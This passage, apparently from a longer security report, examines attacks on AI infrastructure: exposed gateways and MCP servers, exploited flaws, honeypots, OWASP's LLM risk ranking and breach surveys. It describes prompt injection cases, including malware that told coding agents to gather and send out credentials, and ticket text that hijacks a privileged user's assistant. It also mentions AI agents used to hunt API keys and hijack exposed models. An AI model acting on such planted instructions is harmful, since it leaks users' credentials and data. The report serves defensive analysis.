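Companies that use several models often put a gateway in front of them. LiteLLM, a popular one, passes requests to more than 100 providers and holds the keys for them. Wiz scanned about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the open internet and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or needed no key (Shriki, 2026, *Off Guard*). The Hacker News gives the exact count as 294 of 3,074, but describes all 294 as accepting the example key (*Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234"*, 2026).

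The Wiz researchers then used Claude Code to search LiteLLM's source for ways to go further. They found that an arbitrary token could open a valid session through LiteLLM's Model Context Protocol (MCP) interface, and confirmed this on hundreds of gateways. They also found that someone with admin access could run code with full privileges through a feature for custom safety filters. An attacker with the shop's forgotten example key could therefore take over the whole machine and get the credentials for the shop's cloud account.

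MCP servers are harder to count because they have no standard port. Three studies give quite different pictures:

| Study | Servers confirmed | Finding on access |
|---|---|---|
| Girnus and colleagues, late 2025 | 1,467 | 70 let visitors run database queries |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2026 | 7,973 | 40.55% had no authentication |
| Padilla, July 2026 | 640, of which 414 tested | 91.8% of those tested lacked OAuth |

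In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) began with 28,715 candidate servers from two search engines and kept those that completed a proper MCP handshake. Two researchers checked 100 of the results by hand and found one mistake.

The 91.8 percent figure in Padilla's *Exposed by Design* (2026) is easy to misread because a server without OAuth, a standard way for one service to grant another limited access, may still require an API key. In the sample of Zhou and colleagues, about 70 percent of servers lacked OAuth, but 29 percent of all servers used a key or fixed token, leaving about 41 percent with no authentication. Padilla also tested servers as an attacker without credentials would, which may have skewed the sample towards open ones.

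Padilla reported 68 vulnerabilities in the 414 servers, including SQL injection and server-side request forgery. The evidence varies in strength. For one forged request to an internal cloud service, the evidence is that the reply took 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, but not that any data came back.

Of the 464 servers Padilla confirmed in one round, 41.6 percent were gone three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign of hasty development without security review. It could also mean that many were short-lived demonstrations. When Zhou and colleagues sampled servers without authentication, they found mostly tests and demonstrations. However, one server in their sample was a company's customer-records system, which was meant to be internal. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, addresses and phone numbers.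 The missing login was an application failure, but a firewall would have prevented the exposure.

### Flaws that attackers have used

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities for which it has evidence of real attacks. The security company Expel reviewed AI-related flaws in 2026 and found 11 in the catalogue, the latest from August 19:

| Product | What it does | Flaws | Added |
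|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | Builds AI workflows by drag and drop | 6 | May 2025 to August 2026 |
| LiteLLM | Passes requests to model providers | 2 | May and June 2026 |
| Trivy | Scans software for security problems | 1 | March 2026 |
| Ray | Runs AI workloads across machines | 1 | August 2026 |
| MLflow | Tracks experiments and models | 1 | August 2026 |

Under Wang and colleagues' scheme, six of the 11 flaws belong to the application layer. All six are in Langflow, which falls in that layer because it is a tool for building applications. Of the other five, two are in a gateway, two are in tools for running or tracking workloads, and one is in a general security scanner that Expel files under LiteLLM.

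Because every entry needs a CVE number, the catalogue also leaves out exposed databases and mistakes in a company's own code, however many attackers have exploited them.

Expel traces the six Langflow flaws to Langflow, which has to run code and workflows for its users, not properly checking who was asking. Three let people in without a login. In a fourth, Langflow accepted requests from any website, so a malicious page in one browser tab could act for a user logged in to Langflow in another. A fifth was a missing ownership check, which let any logged-in user run someone else's workflow by supplying its identifier.

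If only staff needed to use Langflow, a firewall would have kept outsiders from reaching the endpoints that required no login. It would not have stopped the attack through the browser, because that request comes from an employee's own machine.

The time from disclosure to attack has ranged from hours to months. The cloud security company Sysdig recorded attacks on one of the missing-login flaws, CVE-2026-33017, about 20 hours after its disclosure in March 2026. CISA added the flaw to the catalogue on March 25, roughly a week later, so a catalogue date can fall well after the first attack. A company that installs updates once a month would have been too late by either date.

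Attackers took longer to exploit Flowise, a similar builder. Its developers disclosed CVE-2025-59528 in September 2025, and the security company VulnCheck reported attacks in April 2026. Flowise can start a tool server from user-supplied settings, and it ran those settings as code. According to Expel, Flowise historically left authentication off by default.

No Flowise flaw is among the 11 catalogue entries, even though EPSS, a widely used forecasting system, gave this one a 90 percent chance of exploitation within 30 days. Sekoia, another security company, ran a decoy Flowise server, and an attacker stole its credentials and tried to misuse its agent. Attackers can therefore be targeting a product even if it isn't in the catalogue.

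### The 4.2 percent estimate

Expel concludes that only 4.2 percent of AI-related flaws show evidence of exploitation. Attackers probably do use few of the flaws people worry about, but the exact figure is not very reliable.

Expel tracks more than 1,250 flaws, but its evidence of exploitation covers ten products with 770 flaws in total. It counts 33 flaws with such evidence, or 4.3 percent of the 770 (2.6 percent of 1,250). Nine of the products have three such flaws each, and Langflow has six. These counts match the number of flaws Expel chose to profile for each product, so the 33 looks more like the total it profiled than a count of every flaw attackers have used.

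Expel also defines evidence broadly, including published demonstration code and high EPSS scores, both of which can exist without an attack. Even so, one of the 33, a flaw in Claude Code, has an EPSS score below 1 percent. Nine of the 770 flaws (1.2 percent) meet the stricter test of being in CISA's catalogue.

Alarm about flaws in Ollama has exceeded the recorded attacks on them. EPSS gives Probllama, a path-traversal flaw from 2024, a score of about 90 percent. Cyera gave its figure of 300,000 exposed servers when describing a newer flaw, nicknamed Bleeding Llama, in which a model file declares more data than it contains and Ollama reads past the end of that data into memory that may hold secrets. Neither flaw was in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities when Expel did its review. One likely reason is that most intruders don't need a flaw, since an open Ollama server already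 lets them use a model for free, and the owner may never notice.

That last possibility also makes all these figures less reassuring, because a person who sets up a server once and never updates it is unlikely to keep good logs or report an attack.

### What visitors do with a decoy

Decoy servers, or honeypots, record what attackers try even when no victim reports it. In late October 2026, Vectoral, a fraud-detection company, put 14 online, disguised as careless installations of LiteLLM, vLLM and Ollama. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports that they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks. The first malicious request came within five hours.

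| Type of request | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| Listing models, versions and server health | 76.5% |
| Looking for passwords, keys and configuration files | 7.5% |
| Attacks on other software, such as WordPress | 6.4% |
| Using the model without permission | 5.8% |
| Jailbreaks and attempts to extract prompts | 1.8% |
| Looking for MCP servers and agent tools | 1.4% |
| Tampering with models or admin functions | 0.7% |

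Most visitors were checking what was available. Only about 6 percent of addresses sent requests for a model to produce text, and many of those prompts were tests of which model was actually running, such as a riddle about sheep with different numbers each time. One client sent the same multiplication 6,408 times, or 1.5 percent of all traffic, so shares of requests reflect a few persistent programs as much as attackers in general.

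The most worrying behaviour is in the rarest category, where some visitors tried to replace the model with their own. If this had worked on a real server, the attacker would have controlled every reply, including the tool calls that an application would then execute. In about 40 requests, visitors tried to create a model from a system file such as a password list, which matches the file paths that Rapid7 found on 55 real servers.

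Other decoys attracted attackers seeking money and credentials. Wiz recorded attacks on LiteLLM and MCP servers that included credential theft, cryptocurrency mining and prompt injection, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026). Amazon's decoys recorded attackers using an AI tool called ARTEX to search for API keys in LiteLLM and Dify, a platform for building AI applications. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* notes that this evidence comes from decoys, not from a victim's investigation.

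"LLMjacking" means running AI models at someone else's expense. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that victims have faced fraudulent cloud bills of hundreds of thousands. According to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*, attackers often get in with stolen keys or cloud credentials, so the victim's software need not have a flaw. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal more credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

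A decoy model server will record very little indirect prompt injection, however often criminals use it, because the server has no inbox, no customers and no documents to poison. The small share of prompt attacks in Lenhard's figures therefore can't show that injection is rare against assistants like the shop's.

### Criminal interest in prompt injection

Evidence of criminals using indirect injection is newer and more limited. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools to use it against AI agents. Zscaler also found hidden instructions for agents on live websites. These findings suggest that injection is not only a researchers' concern. But criminals can develop a tool long before they make money with it, and neither finding includes a number of victims.

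The "s1ngularity" attack of August 2025 resembled injection and reached real machines. Attackers compromised Nx, a system that programmers use to build software, and spread malware through it. The malware checked whether the programmer had AI tools such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI installed. If so, according to Girnus and colleagues, it instructed them in plain English to search the machine's files and send out credentials. The agent was a confused deputy here too, but the attackers were already running code on the machine when they used it, so a refusal by the model would have slowed them without keeping them out.

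### Five cases

The table gives the same four facts about five well-documented breaches or exposures:

| Case | Entry point | What failed | Layer | Would a network control have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McHire, 2025 | Staff login with a guessable password | Ownership check on applicants' records | Application | No, apart from the way in |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | Open database ports | Database without a login | Infrastructure | Yes |
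| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Stolen access tokens | Security of code and cloud accounts | Infrastructure | Partly |
| Ray clusters, from 2023 | Open dashboard | The firewall that Ray relied on | Infrastructure | Yes |
| LiteLLM gateways, 2026 | Exposed gateway | Command injection and a second flaw | Model serving | Probably |

McHire is a site where people apply for jobs at McDonald's restaurants by chatting with Olivia, a bot made by Paradox.ai. In June 2025, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry logged in through a page for Paradox staff, using "123456" as both username and password. The account belonged to a test restaurant, but by changing a number in a request, they could open other applicants' chats and contact details without having to trick the chatbot. These numbers went up to about 64 million. Restricting the staff login to Paradox's own network would have blocked this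 login, but any other restaurant account might have given the same access, and restaurants have to reach the site from the internet.

DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, had left a database open to anyone who found it. Wiz discovered it in January 2025 while examining the company's public addresses. The database held more than a million log entries, including secret keys and users' chats, and visitors could run their own queries. The case often appears in lists of AI failures because the data came from an AI application, but a company with no AI products could have made the same mistake.

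Drift is a sales chatbot owned by the company Salesloft. Its customers had given it access tokens to read and update their records in Salesforce, a customer database. Attackers got into Salesloft's GitHub account and then into Drift's cloud account, where they took the tokens. In August 2025 the attackers used these tokens to copy data from hundreds of organisations. Each request carried a valid token, so Salesforce treated it as coming from Drift. A rule that accepted the tokens only from Drift's own IP addresses would have distinguished the attackers' requests from Drift's, and the identity company Okta reported that such a rule had protected it. The table puts the failure in the infrastructure layer because cloud accounts belong there. One could also blame the application for holding so many powerful tokens in one place.

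Ray's dashboard accepts jobs, which are code to run, so anyone who could reach an open dashboard could take over its cluster. Oligo traced attacks back to September 2023 and found that intruders had stolen credentials and mined cryptocurrency. People can reasonably disagree about whether to blame Ray for having no login or the operators for having no firewall, but a firewall would have been enough to stop these attacks. A firewall doesn't protect against the Ray flaw that CISA added to its catalogue in August 2026, which lets a malicious web page use a programmer's browser to send commands to Ray on the same machine.

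In the most recent case, attackers exploited LiteLLM gateways, collected credentials, set up ways to return and mined cryptocurrency, according to Microsoft's August report *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026). Capstone Technologies Group's *LiteLLM Gateway Flaws Let Attackers Deploy XMRig on AI Infrastructure* identifies two flaws, including CVE-2026-42271, which lets an attacker inject system commands. LiteLLM had fixed that flaw in version 1.83.7, and CISA had listed it on June 8, more than eleven weeks before Microsoft's report.

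A gateway doesn't load models, so calling it part of the serving layer is a judgement. If only the shop's application needs the gateway, a firewall can block everyone else, though an attacker who had already taken over the application could still reach the gateway.

### Why famous cases are not a sample

Only one of the five cases is clearly an application failure, and none of the attackers got in by manipulating a model. But these cases became well known for reasons that have little to do with how common their causes are, so they don't show that infrastructure is the weak point.

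Outside researchers tend to find flaws that are visible without internal access. They can quickly check for an open database or a password of "123456" without the company's cooperation, and the finding is easy to explain. A missing ownership check behind a proper login takes longer to find, and an injection that changed one answer in a private assistant may leave no trace that outsiders can see. EchoLeak became public because researchers built the attack and reported it, not because a victim detected it.

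What a security company sells also affects which cases it reports. Wiz, which sells cloud security, found a cloud misconfiguration, and Oligo, which sells tools that detect attacks on running programs, reported such attacks. This doesn't make either report wrong, but a company that sold code reviews would probably have reported different cases.

Cases involving large brands are more likely to reach the news, and DeepSeek's exposed database became public in a week when the company was already making headlines. Researchers reported the McHire and DeepSeek exposures, and there is no public evidence that criminals accessed the data before they did. Counting these cases as breaches alongside Drift, where attackers copied customers' data, would confuse exposed data with stolen data.

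Many breaches are made public without an explanation of how they happened. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists events from a few weeks in November 2026, including breaches at the AI companies Lightning AI and Fireworks, the latter of which affected Cursor, Notion and Uber. It gives each event a single line, which isn't enough to assign the breaches to a layer. Investigators may publish the causes later, or the companies may decide not to disclose them.

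## Incident counts and surveys

OWASP, IBM and Verizon each count many cases rather than relying on a few famous breaches. OWASP collects reports about AI, IBM surveys companies that have had a data breach, and Verizon gathers breaches of every kind. None of them sorts cases by the layers of an AI application, so readers have to do that themselves, and the results depend a good deal on how they do it.

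### OWASP's 2026 ranking

In early August 2026, OWASP (2026) published the third edition of its list of ten leading risks for LLM applications. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' votes on which risks matter most. For this edition, the project also collected 7,714 records of problems with AI and built classifiers to sort the 6,639 that had enough detail. The vote still determines three-quarters of the ranking, and the records determine the rest. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells application security testing, lists the changes in rank. The examples apply each risk to the support assistant.

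| Risk | 2025 | 2026 | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | A ticket contains orders for the assistant |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | A reply includes another customer's address |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | The assistant can delete orders but only needs to read them |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | A downloaded model contains hidden code |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | Someone plants false passages in the training data |
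| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | Long tickets run up the model bill |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | The assistant invents a refund policy |
| Hidden context exposure | 7 | 8 | A customer extracts a password from the system prompt |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | Document search returns files the customer may not see |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | A script in a reply runs in a browser |

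The vote and the records differ most on two risks. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would not have made the list based on the records alone. Misinformation ranked near the top in the records but near the bottom in the vote, and its final rank was only two places higher than in 2025.

Expert judgement and the records agree much better about excessive agency, one of the risks that climbed most. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sponsors the project, says in an OWASP press release (2026) that the two agree most clearly there. Invicti repeats this, but also calls sensitive information disclosure the only risk on which they fully agree.

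Improper output handling, which covers most of the flaws in which software acts on a model's output, fell to last place, but those flaws haven't necessarily become rare. Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, attributes the fall to other risks becoming more urgent. OWASP widened the category this year to include web addresses that a browser fetches automatically, which EchoLeak relied on.

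### How much the records count

OWASP's project leaders gave the records only a quarter of the weight so that one noisy year of data could not override the votes. According to ReversingLabs, they wanted the records to be able to move a risk by a tier but not to rewrite the list.

Averaging the two rankings with these weights would not put prompt injection first. Its place in the records was eleventh at best, while both the vote and the records apparently put sensitive information disclosure second:

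- Prompt injection: 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5
- Sensitive information disclosure: 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.0

A lower score ranks higher, so disclosure would lead the list, but prompt injection kept first place. Perhaps OWASP combined scores instead of ranks, and prompt injection won the vote by a wide margin. Or OWASP may have made an allowance for prompt injection because it considers the records misleading. Invicti's account supports the second possibility, since it gives OWASP's explanation for the low count as the main reason prompt injection stayed first. If that is right, prompt injection's place at the top depends on the explanation being correct.

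### What the 7,714 records contain

Many of the 7,714 records that the press calls incidents are probably only flaws. ReversingLabs reports that the records came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Vulnerability databases list flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them.

The choice of databases also affects the ranking. If the shop's assistant invents a refund policy, nobody issues a CVE number for it, but the incident could well be recorded in a database of AI harms. Misinformation ranked high, but it would probably have ranked lower if OWASP had taken fewer records from the harm database.

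Many cases of misinformation also involve no attacker. Invicti describes a hypothetical programming assistant that reports a nonexistent critical flaw, which an engineer then spends three hours looking for. The application is partly at fault if it acts on such reports unchecked, but the failure has little to do with whether attackers get in through the application or the network.

### Why prompt injection is missing from the records

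OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's reasoning: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Defences stop some attacks, particularly copied ones, and newer models resist more of them, but the explanation has several weaknesses.

Cross-site scripting still topped TrendAI's ranking of weaknesses in AI software, although good defences against it have existed for many years. Heavy investment in defence evidently doesn't always keep a problem out of the databases. Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. If he is right, defences should now be less effective at keeping problems out of the databases than they were.

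The explanation is also hard to disprove, because a low count is taken to show that defences work, while a high count would have been taken to show that the risk is high. OWASP largely accepted the high count for misinformation as a sign of high risk. Testing whether defences lower the count would require counting blocked attempts as well as successful ones. Check Point's detections suggest only that attempts are fairly common.

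Poor detection could produce the same low count, since an injection may leave no obvious trace. According to Digital Watch's *AI breaches push data leak costs to new heights despite global decline*, 13 percent of organisations in IBM's 2025 survey reported a breach of an AI model or application, and another 8 percent did not know whether they had had one.

Victims may also keep quiet, and a flaw in private code rarely gets a CVE number. IBM's 2026 survey does include prompt injection breaches, which cost an average of $5.89 million each, according to eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. At least a few companies therefore reported such breaches to IBM, but the average doesn't show how many.

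Labelling may explain as much as any of these. If OWASP's classifiers gave each record a single label, a risk in eleventh place could have at most one-eleventh of the records, which is 603 of the 6,639, or 9.1 percent. Shifat and colleagues found about twice that share, 18 percent, but ten of their 18 advisories on prompt injection also had the excessive agency label. If those ten had counted only as excessive agency, prompt injection would have fallen to 8 percent. OWASP's classifiers may likewise have counted attacks like EchoLeak, which begins with an injection and ends with a disclosure, only as disclosures.

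Practitioners may also be overrating prompt injection. Attackers often have easier methods, such as using stolen keys and open servers, and some of the people who promote the list sell protection against the risks on it. Wilson, for example, promotes the list and is chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* (Constantin, 2026) advises readers to keep both roles in mind. Still, past records may be a poor guide because the systems have changed. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most LLM applications in 2024 were simple chat interfaces or tools that performed a single step. An attacker who injected a prompt into one of those could steal or damage little.

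Labelling and under-reporting seem the most likely causes of the low count, because they follow from how the databases work and require no assumption about how good defences are. The count is therefore only weak evidence that injection is harmless or that the shop's filters are working.

### OWASP's design advice

OWASP's main recommendation is to stop trying to "build a model that cannot be fooled" and instead contain the model so that it can do little harm when it is fooled. This advice is sound whichever explanation is correct.

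*なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column by the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術, quotes an OWASP example that closely resembles the case of the support manager who asks for a summary of tickets. In the example, an attacker plants text in a support ticket or feedback form, and a model working for a more privileged user acts on it with that user's access. According to Constantin's summary, Wilson recommends using read-only tools, running each request under the user's own identity, checking the model's actions against the shop's rules before they reach other systems, and having a person approve anything that is hard to reverse.

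Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, a company that sells login software, would add short-lived credentials that the shop can revoke. OWASP also advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover everything in the prompt, including tool descriptions and retrieved policies. To limit costs, OWASP recommends spending caps and automatic cut-offs as well as request limits, because a single request to an agent can trigger dozens of operations.

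Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, agrees with the principle but expects companies to respond by adding ever more approval steps. An agent behaves slightly differently every time, so nobody can approve its behaviour in advance the way a reviewer approves ordinary code. Maccherone prefers systems that detect failures quickly and adapt. This is a reasonable objection to reviewing an agent once and then trusting it, but it applies less to the ownership check on orders, which runs on every lookup and works regardless of how the model produced the request. Fast feedback would also come too late for an email the shop has already sent.

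Containment covers only part of the list. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, compared the recommended measures and found that those for six of the ten risks amount to narrow permissions, checks in the application's own code and safe handling of output. Supply chain flaws and poisoned data require checks on where models and data came from, since narrow permissions alone don't prevent a team from installing a malicious model. Unbounded consumption requires budgets, and misinformation requires someone or something to verify the answer.

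### How few companies are behind IBM's figures

IBM's annual data breach survey comes closer to comparing layers. The research firm Ponemon Institute studied 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026, and IBM (2026) sponsored the work and analysed the results. Over 20 percent reported a breach targeting AI models or applications. Two causes tied as the most common, at 27 percent each. One was compromised APIs (the interfaces through which programs call each other), applications or plug-ins, and the other was cloud misconfigurations affecting AI workloads.

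Every organisation in the survey had been breached, so the 20 percent does not apply to companies in general. Cycode, a security vendor, gives the exact share as 21 percent (about 126 organisations), up from 13 percent a year earlier.

IBM's summary doesn't say what the 27 percent is a percentage of, but arithmetic rules out one possibility. If it were all 602 organisations, each cause would account for about 163 of them, more than the 126 that had an AI breach at all. The base is therefore almost certainly the affected organisations:

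- 602 × 0.21 ≈ 126 organisations with an AI breach
- 126 × 0.27 ≈ 34 organisations for each leading cause

With a random sample of 126, a result of 27 percent would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Despite the tie, either cause could really be ahead by up to 13 points at 95 percent confidence, assuming each organisation gave one cause. The survey was not a random sample, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

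Joos (2026), in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic*, reports that at about one in five affected companies, attackers got in through compromised APIs, linked applications or cloud misconfigurations. This conflicts with IBM's own statement, and the figure may instead be the share of organisations that had an AI breach. Joos also reports that using an open or a proprietary model made almost no difference, which fits IBM's view that the weaknesses were mostly in the systems around the model.

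Failures "around the model" can occur in either the application or the infrastructure layer. A compromised plug-in is usually an application failure, while a cloud misconfiguration is an infrastructure failure. By this classification, IBM's leading causes are split evenly between the two layers. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* calls both causes "infrastructure gaps", which would give infrastructure 54 percent and the application none. A compromised API could also be part of a model server rather than the application. In coverage of the previous year's survey, ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* put apps, APIs and plug-ins under supply chain compromises, the most common cause at 30 percent.

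### Access controls and hindsight

Among organisations with an AI-related breach, 92 percent lacked proper access controls for AI, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). However, only 40 percent of all the organisations surveyed used any such controls on their AI models and data.

The gap between 92 and 60 percent is still large. If the 92 percent applies to the same 126 organisations, the figures work out as follows:

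| | All organisations | With an AI breach | Share with an AI breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without access controls | 361 | 116 | 32% |
| With access controls | 241 | 10 | 4% |

On this reading, organisations without controls were nearly eight times as likely to have had an AI breach, but the two percentages seem to measure different things. The 92 percent is the share of breached organisations that lacked *proper* controls, while the 40 percent is the share of organisations that used *any* controls. A company with weak controls could therefore count as lacking them in the first figure but not in the second. If about 40 of the 116 breached organisations had weak controls, the share of breached organisations without any controls would fall from 92 percent to about 60 percent, the same as the overall share.

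Hindsight could easily affect that many answers. A manager whose company has just lost data through an AI system is unlikely to describe its access controls as proper. The causes may also be hard to separate, because a company that neglects access controls probably neglects updates and logging too. Access controls very plausibly prevent breaches, but the survey doesn't show how many.

### Verizon's baseline

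Verizon's annual breach report covers far more cases, though it does not separate AI systems from other software. Its 2026 edition analyses more than 22,000 breaches from November 2024 to October 2025. Contributors include police forces, companies that investigate breaches and national response teams, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*. Attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31 percent of the breaches, and this overtook stolen credentials as the most common entry method for the first time, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026).

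Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that 54 percent of the breaches affected web applications and 5 percent affected network devices. This is perhaps the best modern support for the old claim that most attacks target the application.

The ratio exaggerates the difference in flaws. An attacker who logs in to a company's web application with a stolen password has affected that application, even if its code is perfect. Counting only exploited flaws gives a much smaller gap. In Verizon's 2025 edition, 20 percent of breaches involved an exploited flaw. DomainTools reports that 42 percent of those flaws were in web applications and 22 percent in VPN and edge devices, which sit between a company's network and the internet and include firewalls. If the percentages apply evenly to breaches, then:

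- 0.20 × 0.42 = 8.4 percent of breaches involved a flaw in a web application
- 0.20 × 0.22 = 4.4 percent involved a flaw in a VPN or edge device

The ratio is about two to one. SecurityWeek notes that the share for VPN and edge devices had also risen from 3 percent in the previous edition. This suggests that attackers' preferences can change quickly.

The 4.4 percent seems to contradict another figure from the 2025 edition, in which network devices of all kinds accounted for only 1.5 percent of breaches. The likely reason, according to Eclypsium, which sells security for such devices, is that Verizon used to record remote-access cases under servers and now records them under network devices. This change also accounts for part of the rise from 1.5 to 5 percent in 2026, though Verizon still considers the increase significant.

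Network flaws can take up more of a security team's time than these shares suggest. Eclypsium quotes Pat Opet, head of information security at JPMorgan Chase, as saying half of the critical vulnerabilities the bank handled in the past year were on devices at the edge of its network. A bank may have more of these devices and better-maintained applications than most companies, so the shop's proportion may well be different.

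### One incident in several layers

Suppose an attacker exploits an old flaw in the shop's VPN device to get into its network. The attacker then opens the model server's request log, which requires no login. The log contains full prompts, and a developer has put a database password in the system prompt. The password gives access to every order, so the attacker copies them all.

| What the investigator counts | In this case | Layer |
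|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Flaw in the VPN device | Infrastructure |
| Root cause, according to the server team | Password in the prompt | Application |
| Root cause, according to the developers | Log without a login | Model serving |
| Damaged asset | Customers' order records | Application |

If a hundred shops had this same breach, one report could accurately describe all the attacks as coming through the infrastructure, and another could accurately describe them all as hitting the application. Each team can also call the other's mistake the root cause, because fixing either one would have kept the attacker from getting the password this way.

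The classification of real cases also depends on the criterion used. Of the five breaches and exposures compared earlier, only McHire was clearly an application failure when judged by what failed. Judging by whose data was exposed would add DeepSeek and Salesloft Drift, since the data came from a chatbot and a customer database. Verizon's figures also vary with the stage of the attack being counted. Stolen credentials played some part in 36 percent of breaches, more than exploited flaws did, but attackers used them less often than flaws to gain initial access.

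OWASP's list also mixes these stages, so its single ranking of ten risks compares entry points with final effects. The OWASP diagram that Eric describes has an outer ring of entry points, a middle ring of risks that make an attack worse, and a core of final effects. Excessive agency is in the middle ring, but it can also be an entry point, for example when an attacker has already compromised one of the agent's tools.

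Counting entry points is most useful if the shop wants to know where to put a barrier. If it wants to know which team's practices to change, it needs to count root causes. Counting damaged assets shows which data needs the most protection, but reveals little about who made the mistake. RAND's claim that most failures "originate" in orchestration and glue code is about root causes, so Verizon's 54 percent figure for affected web applications doesn't test it.

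Investigators can avoid some of the problem by recording every step of an attack and counting an incident once for each layer involved. The percentages then add up to more than 100. In Verizon's data, 84 percent of breaches affected servers, 23 percent affected people and 5 percent affected network devices, a total of 112 percent. The categories overlap, so the figures can't be read as shares of one whole, but the overlap shows that many breaches required more than one failure.

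## What reviews, tests, patches and standards achieve

If a breach needs several failures, a company has several chances to prevent it. Assurance means gathering evidence that a system is secure enough for its use, through activities such as reviews, tests and audits. Each activity finds some kinds of flaw and misses others, and researchers have measured the effect of only a few of these activities. Suppose the shop now wants its support assistant to issue refunds, so a mistake could directly cost it money.

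### Reviewing the design

Threat modelling is a structured search for ways to attack a design. A small team could do it for the refund feature in an afternoon:

1. The team draws every route that data takes. Tickets and policy documents go into the prompt, the model's output goes to the payments system, and a confirmation goes to the customer.
2. It marks the trust boundaries on the drawing.
3. At each boundary, it asks what an attacker could send across and whose authority the receiving program would use.
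4. It chooses a check for each answer and decides which part of the code will perform it.

A refund request from the model contains an order number, an amount and a destination account. In step 3, the team would notice that a malicious ticket could influence all three. The payments code could instead read the destination from the original payment and refuse any amount above the price paid. The team can make these decisions in minutes while working from a drawing, but making them after launch might mean changing a live payments system.

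Teams can start from published lists of weak points. RAND names six areas: data inputs and retrieval, tools, orchestration code, access, hosting, and output handling. Under orchestration, it gives the example of a memory system that stores harmful or sensitive material. The shop would face this risk if its assistant remembered earlier conversations, because an instruction planted in one ticket could affect how the assistant handles the next.

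*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) has a longer list, which sorts attacks into 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. One objective, communication compromise, includes tampering with tool calls and with replies from other programs. At an hour each, the subtechniques alone would take the shop 14 working days, so it would have to choose among them. Chang and colleagues suggest choosing by business priorities, acceptable risk, industry, legal duties and the system's architecture. The result then depends on the team's judgement, which the list was supposed to support.

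Threat modelling can find mistakes that no code scanner would detect, because every line of code does what its author intended. EchoLeak exploited such a mistake in an application that mixed outsiders' email with internal documents. A containment design such as CaMeL is also easiest to adopt at the design stage.

However, the evidence for the practice is mostly hindsight. The boundary that the EchoLeak email crossed is easy to identify now that researchers have described the attack, but a team that had never thought of incoming email as hostile might have drawn the same diagram and seen nothing wrong.

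### Checking identity and permission

Authentication verifies who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that person or program may do. RAND's *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks* takes six principles for communication between agents from a software consultancy, and both are among them. Developers need to test them separately because one can work while the other fails.

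Two flaws that Wang and colleagues describe show how. In Lunary, a prompt-management tool, people removed from an organisation could still read, edit and delete its prompt templates by reusing their old login tokens. The tokens identified them correctly, but Lunary never checked whether they still belonged to the organisation. In ClearML, which developers use to manage experiments, a malicious web page could make a logged-in user's browser send requests. The user's login and permissions were valid, but the user had not intended to send the requests.

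Permission tests are cheap to automate because each has an exact right answer. For the order lookup, the shop could test five identities:

| Who asks | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The customer who placed the order | The order |
| Another customer | Refusal |
| A visitor who has not logged in | Refusal |
| A former employee with an old token | Refusal |
| A support manager | The order, with an entry in the log |

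With five tools, this makes 25 tests, which a computer can run in seconds after every change. The tests should call each tool directly, as if an attacker had already fooled the model. If they go through the chat instead, the model may happen to refuse a forbidden request, and the test will pass even though the check is missing from the code.

There is strong evidence that these checks stop particular attacks. A working ownership check would have kept the McHire researchers out of other applicants' chats, whatever password they had guessed. It is less certain how many breaches such checks prevent across an industry, because IBM's figures on missing access controls come from companies surveyed after a breach.

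### Choosing model files

If the shop runs its own model, it also has to decide which files to accept. Requiring the safetensors format is one of the few practices that remove a whole route of attack, but it protects only the weights.

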